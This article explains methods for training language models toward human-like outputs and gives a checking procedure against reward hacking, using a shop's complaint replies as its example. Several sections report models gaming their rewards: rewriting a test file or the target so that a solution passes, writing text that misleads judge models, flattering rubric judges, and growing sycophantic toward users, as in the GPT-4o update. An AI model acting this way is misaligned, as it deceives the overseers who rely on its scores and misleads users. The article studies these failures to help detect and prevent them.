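One of the test programs had two mistakes. It stored the result of Python's sort method, which returns nothing, and it used the wrong symbol for exponentiation. The supervised model corrected only the second mistake. The verifier-only model rewrote the whole program and still got it wrong. VARL's model corrected both mistakes and left the rest unchanged.

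Training against the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues reason that if the discriminator could recognise correct code, it would have rewarded it and so worked as a verifier. The size of an edit is easy to see in a demonstration, but checking whether the edit works requires following what the program does.

VARL's discriminator isn't given the generator's reasoning. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), which Damani and colleagues consider the closest earlier work, also combines a correctness reward with a co-trained discriminator, but its discriminator is prompted to judge whether the reasoning is "reasonable, rigorous, and accurate". This is an approval reward, so it doesn't encourage the generator to reason like a person.

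### Stories and the feature map

Unit tests can't check stories, so Damani and colleagues replaced the verifier with an approval reward. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each generated story with a human story written for the same prompt, and the generated story passed if Gemini preferred it. For the final test, they used GPT-5.5 as the judge, with a different prompt, in case the generator had learned to exploit Gemini.

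GPT-5.5 preferred VARL's stories to the human ones 22 per cent of the time. Verifier-only training scored slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human stories. About 30 per cent were overwritten, which the other methods' stories almost never were. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the win rate because the stories lost coherence and repeated themselves, as in one where the hero's heart swells with joy three times.

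GPT-5.5 also labelled features of the stories, such as genre, tone and pacing. By its labels, VARL's stories were more varied than those from verifier-only training and closer to the human-written ones. No people rated the stories, so these results show only how one AI model judged and described them.

The feature map had a large effect in this experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite described each story under five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality), using at most three sentences for each. The discriminator saw only these descriptions and learned to tell those of human-written stories from those of generated ones.

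When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, the easiest difference to detect. The generator's stories swung between long and short during training, and fewer of them beat the human stories.

A feature map makes the discriminator ignore some differences on purpose. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a person writes output $y$ for prompt $x$, the probability of the description $z$ is the total for all outputs that share it:

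$$p(z \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,\phi(y)=z} p(y \mid x).$$

Two stories with the same description get the same score, so the generator has no incentive to match people in anything the description omits, such as how often they use a stock phrase. Scoring only the description would be like choosing a less perceptive Eva in Christiano's scheme.

The description can also reflect the biases of the model that writes it. Gemini is prompted to assess how well structured each story is and whether it is original or clichéd, so the human-likeness reward depends partly on Gemini's judgments of quality. Gemini also decides whether the story passes, so if it favors a certain kind of ending, that could affect both parts of the reward.

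The other two experiments used simpler feature maps. For bug fixing, the map removed the generator's reasoning and kept the code. For arithmetic, it kept only the two files that the generator had to return. The shop could also use a simple map, which would replace names and order numbers with placeholders before the discriminator reads a reply. A summary would work poorly for the shop because it would remove the wording that makes a reply sound like the staff.

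### Arithmetic with a test the model can change

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an arithmetic task for measuring reward hacking. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. For example, it can make 56 from 2, 29 and 54 by dividing 54 by 2 and adding 29. It returns a solution file and a test file, and it earns the reward if the solution passes that test, so it can also earn the reward by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers can still measure true accuracy by checking the solution against the original problem.

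Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with only the verifier soon learned to rewrite the test. With a KL penalty added, it still cheated more than 96 per cent of the time at every penalty strength they tried. With VARL it cheated 1 per cent of the time, and its true accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained with a test it couldn't change. Cheating under VARL rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest it fell because the discriminator learned to recognise cheating as machine-made once it became common.

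They also tried adding the two rewards. This made little difference to bug fixing, where a small edit is both human-like and a workable fix. Adding the rewards did substantially worse on the arithmetic task, because the model could still earn the reward for passing when the discriminator caught it cheating.

Damani and colleagues think the KL penalty failed because it works token by token, and a tampered file shares most of its tokens with a legitimate one. The penalty was also very small. Suppose the starting model cheats once in 100 tries. Cheating every time then produces a divergence of as little as $\log 100$, about 4.6. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the highest value they tried, the penalty is 0.046. If the model starts with a pass rate of 20 per cent, cheating every time raises its average reward by 0.8. To cancel that gain, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.17, which would probably hold back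 legitimate learning too. In the story experiment, even a $\beta$ of 0.01 limited the gain in win rate.

### Demonstrations that cheat

A tenth of the arithmetic demonstrations contained cheating, which makes VARL's result surprisingly good. An ideal discriminator would push the generator towards the same rate of cheating. If 1 per cent of the generator's outputs contained cheating, the discriminator would give each of those outputs a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or 0.91, which would encourage more cheating. Damani and colleagues don't explain why this didn't happen. Perhaps the generator already cheated so rarely that training had few examples to reward. Whatever the reason, developers shouldn't count on VARL to ignore bad demonstrations.

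Even far fewer bad demonstrations can cause problems in ordinary training. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from o4-mini and kept those that passed the test used as the verifier in training. That test was flawed, so about 1.2 per cent of the solutions they kept were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when they fine-tuned it on these solutions first, reinforcement learning raised its cheating rate to 96 per cent. A developer therefore needs to check demonstrations with something other than the verifier used in training.

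The measure of true accuracy may also miss some cheating. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model used for VARL, can learn to change the target in the solution file to a number it can reach, even without any cheating demonstrations. Damani and colleagues measure true accuracy by running the generated solution file against the original test. That detects a changed test but might accept a changed target, unless the check also restores the original numbers, which they don't mention. The one VARL solution they print does keep the original target.

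o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, so this experiment shows that a discriminator can discourage cheating but provides no evidence about human-likeness. The generators in all three experiments were also small. In Khalifa and colleagues' main experiment, sustained cheating after fine-tuning appeared mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rather than in smaller ones. Success with a 3-billion-parameter model may therefore not carry over to a larger one that is better at finding loopholes.

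### Using a critic when there is no verifier

*Escaping the Verifier* describes RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), a method for tasks with good examples but no verifier. A single language model acts as both the generator and the judge, called the critic, and reasons in writing in both roles. The critic compares answers in pairs without being told which is the expert's, and it can declare a tie.

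These are the rewards for the arithmetic and mathematics tasks:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the generated answer | 0 | 1 |

The critic's best strategy is to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55 per cent sure which answer is the expert's. If the generator's answer to a mathematics problem matches the expert's, the critic cannot tell them apart, so the generator can expect a reward of about 0.6. This gives the generator a steady reward for agreeing with the expert, even though no program checks the answer.

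The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. The arithmetic task resembles the one above but has no test file to tamper with. GPT-5 wrote the arithmetic demonstrations, and human poets wrote the poems.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% correct | 54.4% correct | 57.7% correct |
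| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% correct | 57.5% correct | 66.2% correct |
| Poems, 7 billion | 5.9% wins against human poems | 25.0% wins | No verifier exists |

RARO came closer to the verifier in arithmetic than in mathematics. A critic can check an arithmetic answer by doing the calculation, but checking a mathematics answer may require solving the whole problem. GPT-5 chose the winning poems, so the last row measures one model's preferences and doesn't show whether readers would think a human wrote them.

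These results seem to conflict with the bug-fixing experiment, where a discriminator alone didn't improve accuracy. The difference may come from how the two judges work. Without written reasoning, RARO's critic always declared a tie, and the smallest model's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3 to 35.9 per cent, close to the 35.7 per cent from supervised fine-tuning. When the critic judged each answer without the expert's beside it, accuracy was 36.9 per cent. VARL's discriminator reads one fix at a time and scores it without written reasoning. The tasks differ too, so this is only a likely explanation.

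RARO also needs the critic to train on older answers. Without them, the generator cycled through a few tricks that fooled the critic, the critic ended up declaring ties, and accuracy fell to 35.4 per cent. On poems, the generator's and critic's rewards went up and down even with the older answers included.

Each training step took 15 to 32 per cent longer with RARO than with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps to reach a similar accuracy in arithmetic. However, the developer can keep using the critic after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem and the critic ran a knockout tournament between them, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent.

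### Matching features with a fixed network

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses neither a verifier nor a discriminator. The method feeds each prompt and output to a frozen copy of the starting model. The copy's internal activations provide a long list of numbers, called features, that describes the text.

The generator writes $n$ outputs for a prompt. If $\phi(y)$ is the list of features for the demonstration and $\phi(y_j)$ the list for output $j$, the basic reward is

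$$r_j = 2\,\phi(y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\phi(y_j)\cdot\phi(y_k).$$

Each dot product measures how similar two lists are. The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration, and the second penalises similarity to the generator's other outputs for the same prompt.

For example, suppose the features record only whether a reply from the shop opens with an apology. The list is (1, 0) if it does and (0, 1) if it doesn't. As before, staff apologise in a tenth of their replies and the generator in six tenths. On average, an apology earns $2(0.1) - 2(0.6) = -1$, and any other opening earns $2(0.9) - 2(0.4) = 1$. As the generator apologises less, both rewards approach zero, which they reach when it apologises as often as the staff do.

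The network is fixed, but the reward still changes with the generator's latest outputs. This avoids the main problem with a frozen discriminator.

Jelassi and colleagues tested the method on code and translation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 54.8 per cent of problems on coding benchmarks, compared with 48.3 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 53.5 per cent after training with unit tests. The method also worked on raw code without tests, scoring 54.8 per cent compared with 50.4 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. The generator wrote only eight tokens at a time in training, yet its longer outputs also moved closer to the demonstrations.

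Another measure was cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives a high probability to demonstrations it hasn't seen. For the first set of coding data, it began at 0.338 and fell to 0.207 with feature matching and 0.289 with supervised fine-tuning. Training with unit tests improved the model's answers but raised cross-entropy to 0.774, which means the model became much worse at predicting the reference solutions. None of these measures shows whether a reader could tell the outputs from the demonstrations.

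Damani and colleagues argue that a fixed set of features can miss differences that a discriminator would learn to detect. If a stock phrase barely changes the frozen network's features, the generator can keep overusing it. However, feature matching has no second model to keep in balance with the generator. Damani and colleagues didn't include feature matching in their experiments, so it is unclear whether it or a discriminator would make stories or bug fixes look more human.

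The choice of network may matter less than Jelassi and colleagues suggest. In their coding tests, a larger pretrained network did about as well as the pretrained copy, and a network with random weights did only modestly worse. They have tried the method only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and only with short outputs during training.

### Using the probability of a known answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) also does without a verifier. The generator writes its reasoning, then the training code adds a reference answer known to be right and measures the probability that the generator gives to it. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely earns a higher reward.

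A long answer can have a low probability even when the model gives every token a high probability, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. *RLPR* (2025) averages them instead. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 but the average is 0.9.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, compares these rewards with human labels on general questions. The average probability ranks a correct answer above a wrong one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a model acting as the verifier and 61 per cent for a rule-based program. But these rewards still give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently.

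That limits them to tasks where good answers look much alike. *Escaping the Verifier* includes a reward of this kind as a baseline, which reached 49.3 per cent on the mathematics problems with the 7-billion-parameter model, the best result among the methods RARO was compared with. On poems, it barely improved on the untrained models, and its 7-billion-parameter version won only 3.9 per cent of comparisons with human poems. It would also work poorly for the shop. If an employee had answered the complaint about the kettle with "Sorry about the lid", reasoning that led to "Apologies for the cracked lid" would get little reward, although another employee might well have written that.

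## Checking that a rising score means more human-like outputs

The score will probably rise whichever reward the shop chooses, even if the generator is only exploiting the judge's mistakes. To find out whether the replies have become more like the staff's, the shop's developers need measurements that are not used in training.

### Why optimisation helps at first and then harms

A judge's score reflects both the quality of an output and the judge's mistakes. Suppose the generator writes $n$ replies to a complaint and the software sends the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. With 10 replies, the one sent is usually good. But if one reply in 1,000 is nonsense that the judge scores above everything else, the software sends nonsense 1 per cent of the time with 10 replies, about 10 per cent with 100, and 63 per cent with 1,000.

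Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised outputs against a smaller model and checked them with the gold one.

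For best-of-$n$ sampling, true quality, meaning the gold model's score, followed the curve

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the judge. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, quality peaks at $d = a/(2b) = 2$, which corresponds to about 147 samples.

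| Samples, $n$ | $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The smaller model's score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't show that the peak has passed. Gao and his co-authors chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

If quality and the judge's errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, choosing high scores always improves quality on average. With equal variances, quality rises by an average of half a point for each point gained in score. Ordinary noise therefore doesn't explain the fall in true quality, which requires errors that follow some other pattern, such as a huge score for the rare nonsense reply.

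Larger judges and more labels led to better outputs, though judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $d(a - b\log d)$, and needed more KL divergence to reach the same point, so a KL value that is safe for one method doesn't show what is safe for the other. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

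### How far more data moves the peak

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods from the same family as DPO, the basis of the single-snapshot method described earlier. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxy judges had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 replies. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the greatest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

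$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The logarithm comes from choosing the best of several replies. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ replies beats the average by about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations, so each extra reply adds less than the one before. The comparisons can identify the best reply only among those they cover. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and may do harm.

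By this formula alone, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 25 per cent. The formula fits the data very well ($R^2 = 0.992$), but $\log M$ without the square root fits almost as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to $M$ fits much worse (0.571). Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a generator. The formula describes frozen judges, so it doesn't directly apply to a discriminator that keeps learning.

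### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train Qwen3 models as judges, some of which reasoned before scoring. They then used these judges to train three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

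Nearly every generator eventually earned close to the maximum from its own judge. The gold judge's scores depended on how the researchers had trained that judge:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge (100 = perfect) | Gold judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with written criteria | 89.7 | Showed similar reward hacking |
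| 8 billion, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement with the gold judge on a test set predicted these results poorly. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but generators learned to exploit it. Larger judges without reasoning raised the peak and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

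Reading the outputs shows that the last two rows are not the successes they appear to be. Liu and colleagues examined more than 100 replies from a Llama generator trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The generator had learned to avoid the task and write text that misled judges into giving high scores. The gold judge still gave such replies high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target the trick.

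The training judge had learned to reason from the gold judge, so the two may well have shared a weakness. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and compared replies in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter generator scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. The other two generators didn't do as well on this benchmark, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting model explains the difference.

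### Written criteria

Some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and reward the weighted share of criteria that a reply meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked this approach with three judges that came from different model families and were not used in training. A stronger training judge reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Even among strong judges, those using the rubric preferred the trained model, while those judging overall quality without it preferred the original. A reply can meet every criterion and still be worse in ways the rubric omits.

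A rubric for the shop's replies might give points for an apology, a next step and a date. The generator could include all three in every reply and still sound nothing like the staff. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as common ways of exploiting judges that use rubrics.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the generator to earn the reward with a fixed template. It also found that the exploitation starts late in training, so regular checks can catch a decline that a single score at the end would not show. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against deliberately weakened checkers, scored each output with an exact checker as well, and tracked the gap between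 the two scores at every step. The shop has no exact checker for human-likeness, so it has to combine several imperfect ones.

### A checking procedure

Before training, the shop should set aside a few hundred complaints with the staff's replies, and keep them out of the training data for the generator and every judge. During training, it should save a copy of the generator at regular intervals and have each copy answer these complaints. The shop can then run four checks on the answers, each for a different kind of failure.

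1. Score them with a second judge that never supplies a reward. It should come from a different model family and have different instructions. Its accuracy also needs testing on new examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 code projects used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54.
2. Plot length and variety over time, next to the same figures for the staff. Length can go wrong in either direction. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run that collapsed into very short, empty outputs, which a judge with 72 billion parameters kept rewarding. For variety, the shop could count how many different openings appear in 200 replies.
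3. Measure the discriminator's accuracy on equal numbers of unseen staff replies and fresh generated ones. With 200 of each, a discriminator that guesses will usually score between 45 and 55 per cent.
4. Have people read the replies without knowing who wrote them. Each reader sees a complaint with a staff reply and a generated one, in random order, then picks the staff reply and gives a reason. Some generated replies should be the highest-scoring ones, where exploits tend to collect, and others a random sample, which shows how common any problem is.

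The results matter most in combination:

| Sign | Likely meaning | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training score rises while the second judge's falls | The generator is exploiting the training judge | Go back to a copy from before the fall and retrain the judge on the newest outputs |
| Both scores rise but readers find the replies strange | The two judges share a weakness | Stop the run, add these replies to the hard cases and replace the second judge |
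| Replies become much longer or shorter than the staff's | The judge is using length as a shortcut | Balance the lengths in the judge's training data |
| Replies become more alike | The generator has settled on a few safe answers | Go back to a more varied copy, and update the discriminator more often or reward differences between replies |
| Discriminator is nearly always right | The generator gets little useful feedback | Give the generator more supervised training, or pause the discriminator's updates |
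| Discriminator is right about half the time | The replies match, or the discriminator has stopped working | Test it on replies from an early copy, then train a new one from scratch |
| Readers spot the generator but the discriminator can't | The discriminator misses something readers notice | Check what the feature map hides and add hard cases |

Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator, which failed after about 300 steps, would have set off the length check.

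A check loses some of its value each time the developers use it to make a decision. If they save 50 copies of the generator and keep the one that the second judge scores highest, they are doing best-of-50 sampling against that judge. They should therefore reserve some complaints and some readers for a single test at the end.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Reading one reply at a time can't show whether the generator uses each tone as often as the staff do. For that, the shop can label the tone of each reply and compare the proportions:

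| Tone | Staff | Generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologetic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Matter-of-fact | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cheerful | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |p(z) - q(z)| = \frac{1}{2}(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4.$$

The difference between the tone proportions in the generator's replies and the staff's replies is 0 when the proportions match and 1 when the two groups share no tones. Here, 40 per cent of the generator's replies would need a different tone to match the staff's proportions.

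This distance also limits how accurate a discriminator can be. A discriminator given only the tone does best by labelling apologetic replies "machine" and all others "human", which is right for about 90 per cent of staff replies and 50 per cent of generated ones, or 70 per cent overall. The best possible accuracy on balanced data is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, so a discriminator that is right 90 per cent of the time, like the evaluator Li and colleagues trained for dialogue, implies a distance of at least 0.8 between the full texts.

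Small samples exaggerate the distance. Two random sets of 100 staff replies would differ by about 0.07 on average by chance. The shop can measure this effect by splitting its staff replies at random and comparing the halves. If the generator's replies are about as far from the staff replies as the halves are from each other, the test can't detect any remaining difference.

Even with a distance of zero, the generator could be sending cheerful replies to the angriest customers, because the distance only compares the overall proportions of tones. The shop should therefore also compare tones within each type of complaint. The generator could also send the same apology every time it apologises. Labelling several features, as Damani and colleagues did, catches more differences, but errors in the labels can hide a real difference or create a false one.

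### Turing tests with live questioning

Unlike the checks so far, a Turing test lets people ask the generator questions. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is which.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 such games of up to five minutes each, played by undergraduates and paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific. The win rate is how often the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so random guessing would give 50 per cent.

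| System | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. None of the systems had been trained against a discriminator for this test, so a few paragraphs of instructions accounted for most of the difference in their scores. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators could recognise a weak imitation.

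About 27 per cent of the reasons interrogators gave concerned linguistic style, such as a typo. They often asked about daily life, but questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. They did best when they wrote something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions. Few tried either method, and those who did may also have been more skilled in general.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with GPT-5 and Llama in 396 games of 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages each. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models passed in these longer conversations too. Across all of Jones and Bergen's studies, three systems reached a win rate of at least 50 per cent.

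A newer test, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), used Finnish, a language with much less training data. Segersven and Henttonen preregistered their prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. Judges sent each question to both the model and another person, with no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

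That is close to chance, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the model. With undecided verdicts excluded, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be between about 35 and 70 per cent. The software also instructed the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one obvious clue.

The judges did worst when they relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a person. In the 58 rounds where language was their main reason, the share of wrong answers was 35 percentage points higher than the share of right ones. Judging by memories, feelings and tastes worked slightly better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that whether a model passes depends partly on what the judges know to look for. They cite an earlier test in which a model used rock climbers' slang fluently but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

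### Reading a transcript is harder

Most people who check a generator's work will read finished conversations. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took 500 conversations from an earlier Turing test and gave the transcripts to 109 students and two language models. Each interrogator in the earlier test had talked to a single person or machine.

| Judge | Accuracy |
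|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 64.8% |
| Students reading transcripts | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 reading transcripts | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 reading transcripts | 31.4% |

The students judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human 78 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for real people. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gap was wider: it judged that version to be human 71 per cent of the time and real people 35 per cent. A developer who had used GPT-4 as the judge in training would have rewarded the generator for sounding like that version of GPT-4 rather than like a person. These are old models, but the newer ones that Zhang and colleagues tested for Echo-N1 also struggled to recognise human speech.

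The live interrogators came from social media and the readers from a university, so the readers' inability to ask questions may not explain the whole gap. Still, both groups recognised real people about equally well, and the readers mainly had trouble identifying the GPT models.

A statistical measure did better than the readers. It compares the probability of a text with the probabilities of slightly altered versions, and it classified 69 per cent of the transcripts correctly. Rathi and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same transcripts, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. This kind of measure could still add to the shop's checks, because it may make different mistakes from a prompted judge.

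Longer transcripts don't reliably help. The students were less accurate on them, possibly because the original interrogators had ended the easy conversations early. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where people tried to pick out real group discussions, length had no significant overall effect.

### What a pass shows

The Turing test is relevant to this kind of training because, as Bergen says in UC San Diego's account, it is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. But a pass is limited evidence that a system's outputs match human ones, because it shows only that a particular group of judges, with the time and questions they had, couldn't pick out the human more often than chance.

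*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that models have passed only a very simple version of the test, and that a machine's best possible result should be 50 per cent. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent therefore suggests that its outputs differ from people's, since an interrogator who picked whichever witness seemed *less* human would have been right in 73 per cent of those games. If the shop's generator beat its staff that often, it would probably be overusing features that readers treat as signs of a human writer, such as typos.

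The test also compares the machine with whoever the other witness is. A machine playing a slangy, introverted young person can pass as human without sounding like an employee answering a complaint. The shop should use its own staff as the human witnesses and choose judges who know how the staff write.

Finally, each interrogator sees only one conversation with the machine, so a generator could win every game by telling them all the same story about its weekend, even though no group of people would behave that way. The shop can test for this by showing readers 20 staff replies next to 20 generated ones and asking which set came from the staff.

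## When people are the judges: how ratings differ from what people want

The shop can have people rate its generator's replies and use the ratings as the reward. But a rating is only a stand-in for what people want, even when the rater is honest and careful. Training against ratings will exploit the difference between the two, just as training against a discriminator exploits the discriminator's mistakes.

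### Four gaps

People may like a reply when they rate it but not endorse it later. Suppose a customer shouts at a courier, then asks the shop's chatbot whether that was fair. The chatbot takes the customer's side and gets a thumbs-up. A month later, when the courier refuses to come to the house, the customer may wish the chatbot had suggested an apology.

A reply can also look right without being right. "Your refund will arrive on Tuesday" sounds better than "I can't see when your refund will arrive", so a rater who can't check the shop's accounts will probably prefer it, even if nobody has issued a refund. The popular error in the earlier example of 100 answers won approval in the same way.

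Raters' tastes can differ from users' needs, especially when developers pay people to compare replies to questions someone else asked. A rater may enjoy a reply about the cracked lid that includes two sentences of sympathy and a joke about tea, but the customer, reading it on a phone at work, needs to know when the new lid will come.

Finally, a reply that suits the average rater can fail an individual. Suppose 60 of 100 customers prefer a one-line answer about fitting the lid and 40 prefer numbered steps. A generator trained on average ratings gives everyone the one-line answer. But if the steps take each of the 60 an extra ten seconds to read, while the one-line answer leaves each of the 40 fumbling for ten minutes, sending everyone the steps wastes 10 minutes in total, compared with 400 for the one-line answer. The vote is still 60 to 40 for the one-line answer, because a choice between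 two replies doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found it in the leading AI assistants of the time on four kinds of task, according to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels*. In one test, they added a user's opinion to a neutral question to see whether the answer changed. In another, the user objected to an answer and asked whether the model was sure. The researchers traced part of the habit to human raters, who favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs.

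The raters' preference doesn't have to be strong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The chatbot endorsed what some participants had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. Participants whose actions it endorsed rated its replies about 0.46 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7.

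Suppose a developer rescales those ratings to run from 0 to 1, which makes the difference about 0.077, and trains a generator to maximise them. The starting model endorses the user half the time. With the KL penalty from earlier sections, the best trade-off raises the share of endorsing replies to

$$\frac{e^{0.077/\beta}}{1+e^{0.077/\beta}}.$$

The generator agrees with the user in 68 per cent of its replies when $\beta$ is 0.1, 82 per cent when it is 0.05 and 98 per cent when it is 0.02. It does so even though people rated agreeing and disagreeing replies almost equally.

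Real training usually includes other rewards, such as one for accuracy, which can limit the habit. In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally weakened this effect.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two posts explaining the sycophancy of GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it was trying to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive, and admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail.

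The update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen:

| Reply | Main reward | Reward from users' thumbs |
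|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main reward has a weight of $1-w$, the frank reply scores $0.8(1-w)+0.5w$ and the flattering one scores $0.6(1-w)+0.9w$. The frank reply scores higher when $w$ is below one third. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.2 therefore looks harmless, and so does a second change of the same size when tested separately. Together, the two changes raise $w$ to 0.4, and the flattering reply then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

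The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI did not catch this in its tests before release. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new version.

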